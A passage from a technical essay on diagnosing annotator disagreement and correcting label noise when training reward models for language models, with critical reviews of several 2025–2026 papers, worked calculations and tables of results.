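This comes to 75% when e is about 14.6%.

Or perhaps nobody makes mistakes, but on each pair 85.4% of people prefer one response and 14.6% prefer the other. Two people picked at random then agree with probability 0.854² + 0.146², which is also 75%, and alpha is the same as well. Hiring more annotators won't show which explanation is right, because in both cases each new label has an 85.4% chance of favouring the more popular response.

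Asking the same people to label the same pair again shows why labels disagree. A person's two answers will match 75% of the time if the cause is independent mistakes, and 100% of the time if the cause is a real difference in preferences.

Most batches presumably contain some of each. If everyone has the same flip rate and every pair divides people equally, the chance-corrected rates multiply:

2a − 1 = (2s − 1)(2m − 1)

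Here a is how often two people agree, s is how often one person gives the same label again, and m is how often two people's real preferences match. With a = 75% and s = 85%, m is about 86%. That corresponds to a flip rate of 8% and 8% of people holding the minority preference, so mistakes and real differences contribute about equally to disagreement. This is only a rough guide because pairs vary in difficulty in practice.

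Developers can also investigate disagreement without repeating any questions. If the same people are in the minority on many pairs, for example because they always choose the shorter answer, independent mistakes are an unlikely explanation. Checking for this requires many labels from each person and a record of who gave each one.

### Repeating, swapping and rewording

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat test. People compared two chatbot answers to questions they had once asked, and one of the answers drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten people judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with a margin of error of at least 11 points either way. If every change came from independent mistakes, the flip rate would be 20% per judgment. That estimate is probably too high, because a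 switch to "about the same" also counted as a change.

Self-agreement was 74% when the first answer had been "much better" and 59% when it had been "slightly better". Pressing the wrong button should be equally common in both groups, so the gap suggests that many reversals were close calls. But the second group had only 29 pairs, so the gap could be due to chance. The researchers used only the clear preferences for their reward model, which left 291 of 821 judgements. This discarded most of the data and still left unreliable labels, since people had failed to repeat about a quarter of their clear choices.

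Self-agreement also limits a reward model's measured accuracy. If people repeat 74% of their choices and the inconsistency comes from independent mistakes, a model that knew their real preferences would match only about 85% of the labels. The study's reward model matched 73%, which is a better result against a ceiling of 85% than against 100%.

A developer can check annotators against experts instead of repeating questions. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares the two methods mathematically and finds that repeats can be more informative if careful annotators are consistent. One reason is that experts may also be unsure about a close pair, so disagreeing with one is weak evidence of carelessness. But repeats can't detect systematic error, because annotators will probably make the same mistake again. Catching it requires a judge with better information, such as someone who can see the simulated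 hand from a second camera angle.

In an order test, the annotator sees the same two responses again with their positions swapped. If an annotator picks the same response 85% of the time when the order is unchanged and 75% of the time when it is swapped, then position decided about 10% of the choices, because choices based only on position switch to the other response when the order is swapped but not when it is unchanged. Randomising the order stops position bias from favouring either response on average, but the bias still adds noise.

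A rewording test changes the wording of a question but keeps its substance. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent. They reject a pair in which the first question is whether a response is accurate and the second is whether it is accurate and complete, because the second adds a criterion. The weak point of this test, including in their own study, is deciding which questions are equivalent.

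### Answers that may not be preferences

In a 2026 ICML position paper, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether labels reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They sort answers into four kinds.

| Kind of answer | How it arises | Typical sign | Proposed treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Large changes when the question is repeated | Exclude it or give it less weight |
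| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgement on the spot | Changes with wording or context | Ask better questions, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the task or the response | Illogical answers, such as a high score for a reply that only repeats the prompt | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, sometimes a weak one | Stable across repeats and rewordings | Train on it and represent disagreement |

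Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four kinds need different treatment, in response to the objection that a richer noise model could account for all of them, for example by giving each annotator a separate flip rate. A constructed preference reveals something about what the person values if the wording stays fixed, whereas a non-attitude contains no preference to recover.

The four proposed tests are the repeat, rewording and order tests, and a test of whether a person takes a consistent position across different questions about the same value. None of these tests detects people who read a word like "helpful" differently but apply their own reading consistently. Detecting them requires interviews, or statistical checks on whether a question works the same way in different groups.

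Their evidence comes from ratings in two existing datasets. One is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of similar exchanges that the same person had rated, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. They then narrowed these to 44 cases with the same prompt, response and model, where the average difference was 35 points. They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

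The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's ratings on seven pairs of similar prompts. They considered the prompts in three of the pairs equivalent, but an annotator's two ratings for these pairs differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. In each of the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful, but annotators rated it more than 15 points less harmful than its partner 7.9% of the time.

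To show that this matters for training, they gave each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency score and split the group at the median. They report that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority label (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the mean rating by over 13 points.

### Weighing the inconsistency evidence

Both of those figures appear to overstate the effect of filtering. In the simulation, panels of five annotators voted on each prompt. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the majority on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 of 150, about the published 18.6%. Filtering out the *consistent* annotators therefore had a fairly similar effect, and some of the changes may come from drawing panels from a smaller pool. The paper doesn't report results for a random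 half, which would have been a useful comparison. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, and dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall mean by about half that, 6.6 points.

The paired items also weren't always identical. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had the same prompt but only 65 had the same response, so about half compare ratings of different answers. For exact repeats, the paper reports 44 cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points but not how many were stable, so the inconsistency rate for identical items is unknown. An appendix reports that 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, at the same similarity threshold that gave 20% of 683. It doesn't explain the difference, which may be because the appendix analysis matched prompts without matching responses.

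Identical text can appear in different circumstances. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, both responses come from the same model, so the same reply can appear twice on one screen or at the end of two different conversations. If someone gave the same reply two different scores on one screen, the difference would reflect noise in how they use the slider, not a change of mind over time. A polite "You're welcome" might deserve different scores after a good conversation and a useless one.

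The PluriHarms pairs raise a similar problem. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each seed prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two per seed, so similar prompts may be versions written to differ in harm. The reactor pair had average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so annotators as a group saw a difference that the researchers did not. Two questions about reverse-engineering an app to find security flaws are better evidence, because their averages were close (48.2 and 49.3) but 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart.

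The larger worry is that filtering may remove people with unusual views. The inconsistency score divides the spread of a person's ratings across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the spread across random sets of that person's ratings. It doesn't use repeated questions. Someone who rates every self-harm prompt 90 would look very consistent, while someone who gives 5 to a question about prevention and 95 to a request for methods would look inconsistent, even though the two prompts deserve different ratings. This may partly explain why less consistent annotators gave lower average ratings.

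Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the inconsistency score, so filtering by it probably wouldn't remove one demographic group. It would still tend to remove lenient annotators, whose leniency can be a considered view, because more inconsistent annotators tended to give lower average harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, while people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. These traits and a few others explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits.

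The classification of the 44 PRISM cases is also partly circular. All 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes, but the coding rules define a non-attitude partly by whether the coder can imagine anyone having a preference about the content. The paper still makes a good case that annotators sometimes score identical text very differently, and that asking for a score out of 100 on a greeting is a waste of money. Whether filtering improves a reward model is an open question, as the paper acknowledges. A developer who wants to filter should at least base the decision on exact repeats.

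### Reasons visible in the responses

Zhang and colleagues read pairs on which annotators disagreed. They counted a pair as divergent if annotators picked different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs met this definition, as did 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers developed a list of causes from 100 divergent pairs in each dataset, and three of them then used it to label another 50 from each. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

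| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model claims it can't do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

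They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error, with more than 75% of cases influenced by factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. The table supports a weaker claim. Its last row counts responses with flaws that some annotators missed or took less seriously, but it doesn't count slips, which leave no trace in the text of a response. Nearly any two responses differ in length or format, so a researcher looking for a reason why annotators disagreed will usually find one. Nobody asked the annotators to judge the pairs again. The definition of divergence also left out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, where reversals are probably most common.

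So we still don't know how many labels are mistakes. The study does show that disagreement often has an understandable basis. This is compatible with the 68% self-agreement in the memory study, because someone who likes detailed answers can still choose the brief one on a busy day.

*Beyond Consensus (2026)* proposes a broader scheme that traces disagreement to the data (such as an ambiguous prompt), the task (such as unclear instructions or a confusing interface) or the annotators themselves, and separates systematic from random variation within these sources. The sources can interact. For example, if different groups read an ambiguous prompt differently, they disagree consistently in a way that looks like a clash of values, though clarifying the prompt might remove the disagreement.

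### Diagnosing a batch, step by step

Repeats are cheap enough for routine use. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and preferably in a different session. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label batch costs $250, and those 500 repeats would estimate the batch's self-agreement to within about 4 percentage points. They also recommend 15–20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to identify someone who is guessing, but the margin of error, nearly 20 percentage points, is too wide to rank careful annotators.

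The steps below start with labels the developer may already have. Repeats come before the swap and rewording tests because those need a baseline.

1. Measure agreement on overlapping pairs, corrected for chance, for the whole batch and then for each pair of annotators and each type of prompt. If one person stands out, read some of that person's labels and ask for reasons before removing any.

2. Repeat some pairs exactly. If self-agreement is about as low as agreement between people, inconsistency explains most of the problem. Drop items that give people no basis for a preference. Where reversals are mostly close calls, allow ties or collect more labels. Where they come from a few people, retrain those annotators or give their labels less weight. A loss function that allows for a known flip rate can handle what remains.

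3. Repeat some pairs with the positions swapped. If self-agreement falls further, randomise the order in the whole batch and look for something in the layout that favours one side.

4. Reword the instructions for a random half of the annotators. If their choices shift, replace vague criteria with specific ones, such as accuracy and clarity in place of "helpfulness", and relabel a sample. Discussion can help as well. In the hate speech study, which labelled posts from Myanmar, agreement rose from 69% to 93% over repeated peer feedback sessions. People may also converge by deferring to a confident colleague, so it is worth testing the new instructions on annotators who missed the discussions.

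5. Check a sample of the stable answers against a judge with better information, such as a subject expert or someone with time to look up sources. If annotators agree with themselves and one another but not with this judge, suspect a systematic error. Give annotators the missing information, or move those questions to people who have it.

6. Interview some of the people who still disagree, to make sure they were answering the same question. If they were, treat the difference as genuine. Keep the minority's labels instead of replacing them with the majority vote, record who gave each one, and fit a model that can represent more than one set of preferences.

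## Fitting a reward model to labels that are sometimes wrong

Repeats, swaps and expert checks can show roughly how many labels in a batch are wrong, but not which ones. The developer still has to fit a reward model to the batch, and usually starts by ignoring who gave each label and assuming that every label is equally likely to be a mistake.

### How flips change the fitted reward

Suppose that annotators really prefer response A to response B with probability P, and that a slip then reverses the label with probability e. A label favours A if the annotator preferred A and made no slip, or preferred B and did. Together these have probability

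P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = (1 − 2e)P + e

With P = 0.90 and e = 0.20, this comes to 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 90% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 2.20, and a 74% preference to a gap of 1.05. A still has the higher reward, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. The table gives the fitted gap for other cases, assuming unlimited labels.

| Real gap | Real preference for A | Fitted gap, flip rate 5% | Fitted gap, flip rate 20% |
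| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 1.82 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.82 | 1.36 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 2.94 | 1.39 |

If labels are flipped at a rate e, small gaps in the fitted reward shrink to about 1 − 2e times their true size. Large gaps shrink much more, because at a flip rate of 20% the better option can't be preferred in more than 80% of labels, however obvious the choice.

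Smaller reward gaps affect the policy much as a stronger KL penalty would. If τ = 1 and the initial policy picks A half the time, training on the fitted gap of 1.05 gives a policy that picks A 74% of the time instead of 90%. Halving τ brings this back to 89%. But no single value of τ corrects every pair, because gaps of different sizes shrink by different factors. A gap of 5, for example, shrinks by a factor of almost four.

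Uneven shrinkage can also change the order of responses that annotators never compared directly. Suppose response A's true lead over a poor response C is 4.5. Response B leads D by 2, and D leads C by 2, so B is 4 above C and should rank below A. At a flip rate of 20%, A's lead over C shrinks to 1.35. The two leads of 2 shrink to about 0.99 each, or 1.97 in total, so the fitted reward ranks B above A. Long chains like this are rare for language models, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. But a reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so similar distortions could presumably arise between kinds of response.

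### Why some upsets are useful

An upset occurs when an annotator picks the response with the lower reward. Without upsets, a larger gap between the rewards the model assigns to the two responses would always fit the labels better, so the size of the gap would depend only on when the developer stopped training or on a penalty for large rewards.

Comparing two responses directly gives a good measure of the gap between them only when they are close enough that the worse one wins fairly often. From n comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(nP(1 − P)). With 100 comparisons, this is 0.2 for a gap near zero and 1.2 for a gap of 5, where the worse response wins about once in 150 comparisons. About half the time, 100 labels on a pair with a gap of 5 will contain no wins for the worse response, so they set no upper limit on the gap. A developer who needs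 to know the size of a large gap can get a better estimate by collecting comparisons with responses of intermediate quality and adding up the smaller gaps.

Slips make responses look closer in quality than they are. With a flip rate of 5%, the worse response in a pair with a reward gap of 5 wins 5.6% of the time instead of 0.7%, so a plain Bradley-Terry fit underestimates the gap. A good correction would therefore discount such upsets in obvious pairs but keep most of their weight in close ones.

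### Corrections that assume a flip rate

Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers match the annotator's real preference, so the flip rate is 5%. In the loss, they replaced the predicted preference P with 0.9P + 0.05.

The correction weakens the pull of a label that contradicts the fitted gap, especially when the gap is large. In a plain fit, a label that contradicts a gap of 5 pulls with a strength of 0.99, where the maximum is 1. The correction lowers this to 0.11. For a label that contradicts a gap of 1, the strength falls only from 0.73 to 0.61. This helps if the fitted gaps are roughly correct. But if the reward model is confidently wrong about a pair, with a gap of 5, a correct label also pulls with a strength of only 0.11, and iterated reward learning relies on such labels to fix confident errors. Refitting the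 reward model from the original language model in every round, as Ziegler and colleagues did, should reduce the problem.

Label smoothing is a simpler technique, which changes the targets in the loss. Instead of training the model to give the recorded choice a probability of 1, developers train it towards 1 − e. If g is the fitted gap in favour of the recorded choice and ℓ(g) is the ordinary loss, the smoothed loss is

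(1 − e)ℓ(g) + eℓ(−g) = ℓ(g) + eg

The extra term penalises large gaps, which helps when a reward model would otherwise become overconfident from a single label per pair. But smoothing doesn't undo the effect of flips. In the example with a real preference of 90%, flips reduce the gap from 2.20 to 1.05, and smoothing with e = 0.20 reduces it further, to 0.59. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) found that smoothing did not help with corrupted labels in robot simulations.

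Reversing the sign of the correction removes the bias. Chowdhury and others proposed such a loss for DPO in 2024, and it also works for an ordinary reward model:

[(1 − e)ℓ(g) − eℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2e) = ℓ(g) − eg/(1 − 2e)

To see why it is unbiased, let g be the gap in favour of the response that the annotator really prefers. The label is right with probability 1 − e and reversed with probability e, so the average corrected loss is

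{(1 − e)[(1 − e)ℓ(g) − eℓ(−g)] + e[(1 − e)ℓ(−g) − eℓ(g)]} / (1 − 2e) = ℓ(g)

The ℓ(−g) terms cancel, and (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e. With enough labels, the fit in the example therefore recovers the real gap of 2.20.

This accuracy requires more labels. At a flip rate of 20%, estimating a real preference of 90% to a given precision takes about six times as many labels as it would without slips. The loss also has no lower limit. At e = 0.20, once a gap is large, each further unit in favour of the recorded label reduces the loss by about a third of a point. A reward model that can memorise a batch could therefore keep widening its gaps, including those based on wrong labels, so developers need to stop training early or penalise large rewards.

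The correction also depends on knowing the flip rate e, and overestimating e is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose the real flip rate is 10%, so that a 90% preference appears as 82%. A developer who assumes 20% will calculate a corrected preference of (0.82 − 0.20)/0.60, or 103%, which no finite reward gap can fit. If the real rate is 20% and the developer assumes 10%, the corrected preference is 80% and the gap is 1.39, which is too small but closer to the true gap than the 1.05 obtained without any correction.

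Estimates of the slip rate e from repeated questions tend to be too high, which is the dangerous direction. The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for annotators reversing their choices on close pairs, so counting these reversals as slips corrects for them twice. A safer estimate comes from obvious pairs, such as a good answer and an answer to a different question. Annotators who want the good answer will almost never choose the other one on purpose, so the error rate on these pairs is close to e. With 400 such pairs and an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. However, annotators may slip more often on difficult pairs, which this test would miss.

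### Removing or replacing suspicious labels

Developers can look for individual labels that seem wrong instead of correcting the loss. Neural networks usually learn patterns that hold for many examples before they memorise exceptions, so many filtering methods train for a while, then drop or downweight the labels with the highest loss. Co-teaching (2018) trains two networks, each of which selects low-loss examples for the other to train on.

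High loss on a label is weak evidence of a slip when real preferences are mixed. With a real preference of 90% and a flip rate of 20%, 26 of every 100 labels favour the less popular response. Of these, 18 are slips and 8 are sincere. Removing all 26 leaves only labels that favour the other response, so the fitted reward gap grows without limit. In a closer pair, with a real preference of 70% and a flip rate of 10%, only 7 of the 34 labels for the less popular response are slips. About four in five of the discarded labels would be sincere, and those labels are needed to estimate the size of the gap.

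Relabelling keeps more of this information. If three people with the same preference judge a pair, each with a 20% flip rate, the majority label is wrong about 10% of the time. But a developer who relabels only high-loss pairs will miss mistakes that agree with the reward model, and the batch will drift towards what the model already predicts. To limit this, the developer can also relabel some randomly chosen pairs, and train on all the judgements of a pair instead of replacing them with the majority choice.

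### When some items are harder to judge than others

Using a single flip rate means assuming that annotators are as likely to mislabel an obvious pair as one with a subtle factual error. Mistakes can also be more common in one direction than the other. Let P be the share of real preferences that favour A, μ the chance that a real preference for A is labelled as B, and ν the chance that a real preference for B is labelled as A. The share of labels favouring A is then (1 − μ − ν)P + ν.

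Suppose A is accurate and B contains a well-written falsehood that annotators often miss, so a true preference for A is recorded as B with probability μ = 0.60, and a true preference for B is recorded as A with probability ν = 0.05. If the true preference for A is 90%, the labels favor A only 36.5% of the time, and the fitted reward ranks B higher. Correcting this pair requires its own values of μ and ν, and one noisy label isn't enough to estimate them.

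Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, try to address this problem by using the labels of similar responses. Their method, SelectiveRM, works on labels that mark a single response as good or bad, and it doesn't need any verified labels. It has four steps.

1. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together.
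2. The method calculates a cost for matching each recorded label with each of the reward model's predictions. The cost is the distance between the two texts plus the disagreement between the label and the prediction.
3. An algorithm finds the cheapest way to match a fixed share of the labels with predictions. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that deals with such matching problems.
4. The reward model trains on the matched labels, and the process repeats. If the developer thinks that 20% of the labels are wrong, the algorithm matches 80% and leaves out the most expensive.

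The method therefore tends to keep a label if it agrees with the predictions for similar texts. This can filter out scattered mistakes but not systematic ones, because when annotators usually miss a falsehood, similar texts will have the same wrong label. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail when noise resembles a consistent pattern. It could also discard a stable minority view as noise. The method's mathematical guarantee doesn't cover this loss, since it limits the error only on the labels that are kept.

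In October 2026, much the same group published a method that relies on a small set of verified labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, train one network to estimate μ and ν for each response. They use the estimates to convert each recorded label, with good as 1 and bad as 0, into a corrected value:

(label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If both rates are 0.20, a recorded 1 becomes 1.33 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.33. Over many noisy recordings, these values average to the true label. The method then uses optimal transport to measure how far the corrected labels are from the verified labels of similar responses, and adjusts the estimates to reduce this distance. A second network then learns the reward with the unbiased loss, using a separate μ and ν for each response.

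This argument looks weak where it uses averages over many possible flips to prove that the method finds the true rates, because training uses one recorded label per response. For any valid rates, the formula turns a recorded 1 into a value of at least 1 and a recorded 0 into a value of at most 0, so it never moves an individual wrong label towards the right answer. The researchers generated the flips themselves and could have compared the estimated rates with the true ones, but the paper reports no such comparison. The evidence that the estimates are good is indirect and comes from the reward model's performance.

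### Gains on simulated noise

Both papers used HelpSteer, which contains human ratings of helpfulness; UltraFeedback, which contains scores from GPT-4; and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains ratings of how harmful a response is. The researchers split each scale into two classes, treated these as the true labels and then flipped some of them. The main tests of SelectiveRM used a flip rate of 20%. For CleanRM, the flip rate varied from response to response, and the researchers set aside 5% of the labels as verified.

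The table shows R², which is 1 if the predictions match the unflipped test labels exactly and 0 if they do no better than always predicting the average. The two tests used different noise, so scores are not comparable between them.

| Test | Reward model | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SelectiveRM's | Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| SelectiveRM's | Best rival | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
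| SelectiveRM's | SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |
| CleanRM's | Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM's | SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM's | Best rival | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM's | CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Both methods clearly beat ordinary training, but they beat the best alternative by much less. The improvement is largest on HelpSteer, probably because its classes are so uneven. The reported errors imply that only about one label in ten belongs to the rarer class. At a flip rate of 20%, 18 of every 26 labels recorded in that class would be wrong, so almost any method that gives those labels less weight should help.

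Pan and colleagues found that SelectiveRM still reached 0.279 on HelpSteer when it dropped labels it assigned a high cost but ignored text similarity, so dropping labels seems to account for most of the gain. The method also degrades slowly, with its R² on PKU-SafeRLHF falling from 0.791 to 0.772 as the flip rate rose from 5% to 20%.

Separate flip rates mattered most for CleanRM. When Pan and colleagues replaced them with one rate for the whole dataset, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. It fell only to 0.232 when they kept the separate rates but put them into the predicted probability, as Christiano and colleagues had done with a single rate.

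These tests probably favour CleanRM. The researchers varied the flip rate using the predictions of a reward model trained on clean data, so a similar network could learn the rate from the text. Human mistakes also depend on tiredness, missing knowledge and the layout of the screen. In addition, 5% of HelpSteer is nearly 2,000 verified labels, more than the "few" in the paper's title suggests. The obvious cheaper alternative is to train a reward model on these labels alone, but the paper doesn't show how well that would work.

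CleanRM also doesn't yet apply to comparisons. It leaves this extension for later work, along with what to do where verified labels are too expensive.

### How many labels are really wrong?

Simulated flip rates of 5–20% are reasonable only if real batches contain similar numbers of mistakes. Pan and colleagues offer some striking estimates.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share estimated to be noisy |
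| --- | --- | --- |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and SHP draws its preferences from votes on Reddit. The estimates come from Cleanlab, a program that flags a recorded label when a trained model predicts a different one with high confidence. The paper doesn't report that anyone rechecked a sample of the flagged labels.

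A flagged label could be a slip, a sincere minority choice, a close call or a correct label that the trained model gets wrong. The estimate counts all of these as noise, so it treats genuine disagreement as error.

The way Pan and colleagues formatted the data may have raised the HH-RLHF figure further. They counted 321,600 samples, twice the number of comparisons in the dataset's training set, so they apparently treated the two responses in each comparison as separate samples, one labelled good and the other bad. But the preferred response in a pair of poor answers can be worse than the rejected response in a pair of excellent ones. Both responses could then look mislabelled, even though the annotators made no mistakes.

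A flip rate of 39% is also hard to believe. If everyone wanted the same thing and each label had an independent 39% chance of being wrong, two annotators would agree on only 52% of pairs. The same calculation for SHP gives 50%. Groups of annotators in several other datasets agree on 70% or more of pairs.

Low estimates can mislead as well. GPT-4 supplied the scores in UltraFeedback, and a language model that repeats the same mistake produces very predictable labels. The estimate of 6.1% therefore shows that the scores are mostly predictable, but they could still be wrong. Pan and colleagues treated the three datasets with low estimates as close enough to the truth to test their method on, so their R² measures how well a reward model recovers the original labels, including any systematic errors.

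The estimate also sets how many labels SelectiveRM discards, which would be about 39% on HH-RLHF. Before discarding them, a developer should randomly sample a few hundred flagged and unflagged labels and apply the tests that distinguish error from disagreement.

### What label noise does to the trained policy

A reward model that recovers well from label noise can still mislead a policy, because policy training favors whatever behavior the reward model overrates. Lee and colleagues studied this with six simulated annotators on two walking and two object-handling tasks for simulated robots. The first annotator always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The second did the same but reversed 10% of its labels. The third chose between clips with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The fourth could call a tie, the fifth could skip a pair in which neither clip showed much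 progress, and the sixth gave extra weight to the end of each clip.

An updated version of the method by Christiano and colleagues and the newer PEBBLE were tested with ten runs in each setting and no information about the type or amount of noise. Both did fairly well when the labels were correct but often did poorly with the annotator that reversed 10% of its labels and the one that followed the Bradley-Terry formula.

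The second failure is more surprising because the reward model assumed exactly the formula that produced the labels, so a wrong assumption about annotators can't explain it. It probably happened because inconsistent labels carry less information, and the policy had the same limited number of them. More labels might have helped, but correcting the loss wouldn't have.

Ties, however, were useful on Quadruped, a difficult task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. Policies did better with the annotators that could call ties or skip pairs than with the one that always chose the better clip. When an annotator has to choose between two almost equal clips, the label looks as decisive as any other. A tie is more accurate because it shows that the gap is small.

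Ibarz and colleagues also wanted to know how much harm labelling mistakes did in Atari games. They considered four possible reasons why a policy trained on human labels might score badly: the reward model fitted the labels badly, the policy failed to maximise the reward, the annotators mislabelled clips, or the annotators wanted something other than a high score. To separate the last two, the researchers ran simulated annotators with a known rate of mislabelling.

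Montezuma's Revenge was very sensitive to labelling errors, probably because so few of its labels involve any points that a few wrong ones can outweigh the rest. In most of the nine games, though, policies trained on human labels scored about as well as those trained on error-free simulated labels, and in Beamrider they scored higher. Ordinary labelling mistakes seem tolerable when people keep giving feedback during training and each behaviour appears in many comparisons.

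Both optimal-transport papers test trained language-model policies. The researchers trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF, used each one to train a policy, and then tried to get harmful answers with jailbreak prompts, which are designed to bypass safety training. Another language model judged whether each response was safe. The table shows the share of safe responses after ordinary reward training and after training with the new method.

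| Policy | Method | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SelectiveRM | 72.7% → 74.5% | 21.7% → 26.8% | 65.8% → 68.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B | SelectiveRM | 95.3% → 96.5% | 78.4% → 82.0% | 78.2% → 79.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | CleanRM | 66.5% → 79.4% | 28.7% → 51.5% | 59.5% → 75.0% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | CleanRM | 52.2% → 69.6% | 39.9% → 58.2% | 46.3% → 57.5% |

Some of SelectiveRM's gains may be due to chance. HarmBench had 2,000 test cases, so the difference between two Qwen2.5 policies has a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points if their responses vary independently. CleanRM's gains are too large to be explained this way, though neither paper reports repeated training runs.

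The tests would also give a score of 100% to a policy that declined every request, and neither paper reports whether the safer policies had become less willing to answer harmless questions. The researchers trained for only 20 steps to avoid overoptimisation, so the results don't show whether a corrected reward would remain reliable over longer training. They also didn't train a policy on the original labels before the flips, which would have shown how much damage the noise did and how much of it the new methods repaired.

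### When the model of mistakes is wrong

All these corrections assume something about how people make mistakes, and the assumption will never be exactly right. In 2022, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved that when a system infers a reward from human behaviour, a small error in its model of that behaviour can, in specially constructed cases, lead to an arbitrarily large error in the reward. Under further assumptions that they considered reasonable, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error, so improving the model of human mistakes should also improve the reward.

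Underestimating the flip rate only makes the fitted reward gap between two responses too small, while overestimating it can make the gap infinite. To check how much the assumed rate matters, a developer can fit the reward model at several rates, such as 0%, 5% and 10%, and compare which responses score highest. If the same responses score highest each time, the exact rate hardly affects the policy.

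This check only covers random mistakes. The annotator in *B-Pref* that focused on the end of each clip made a different kind of mistake, discounting each step by 10% for every later step in the clip. Suppose one clip earns a reward of 10 on the first of its 25 steps, and another earns 5 on its last step. This annotator values the first clip at about 0.8 and the second at 5, so it prefers the worse clip every time, and no flip rate below 50% would restore the right order. The developer would have to include the discount in the reward model's formula, or show clips short enough that annotators judge the whole clip.

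## Estimating how reliable each annotator is

A single flip rate for a whole batch gives a careless annotator's labels the same weight as a careful one's. If developers record who gave each label, they can estimate how accurate each person is and weight their labels accordingly. Accuracy here means the chance that a person's label matches the correct answer to a comparison, so it only makes sense where annotators want the same thing.

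### Votes and weights

The simplest way to combine several labels on a pair is a majority vote, which needs no estimate of anyone's accuracy. Suppose five annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.94

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 6%, but only because the mistakes are independent. Suppose the right choice in 10% of pairs depends on spotting a well-hidden falsehood, and all five annotators miss it. If their other mistakes are independent, and each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall, the majority is right on 89% of pairs. Even a panel of 500 could not get above 90% if they all missed the same falsehoods.

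A majority vote also gives every annotator's label equal weight. Suppose one annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 prefers response A, and two with accuracies of 0.6 prefer B, so B wins the vote. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the first label multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Each of the other two multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, or 2.25 together. The odds are then 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, in favour of A, so A has an 80% chance of being the better response.

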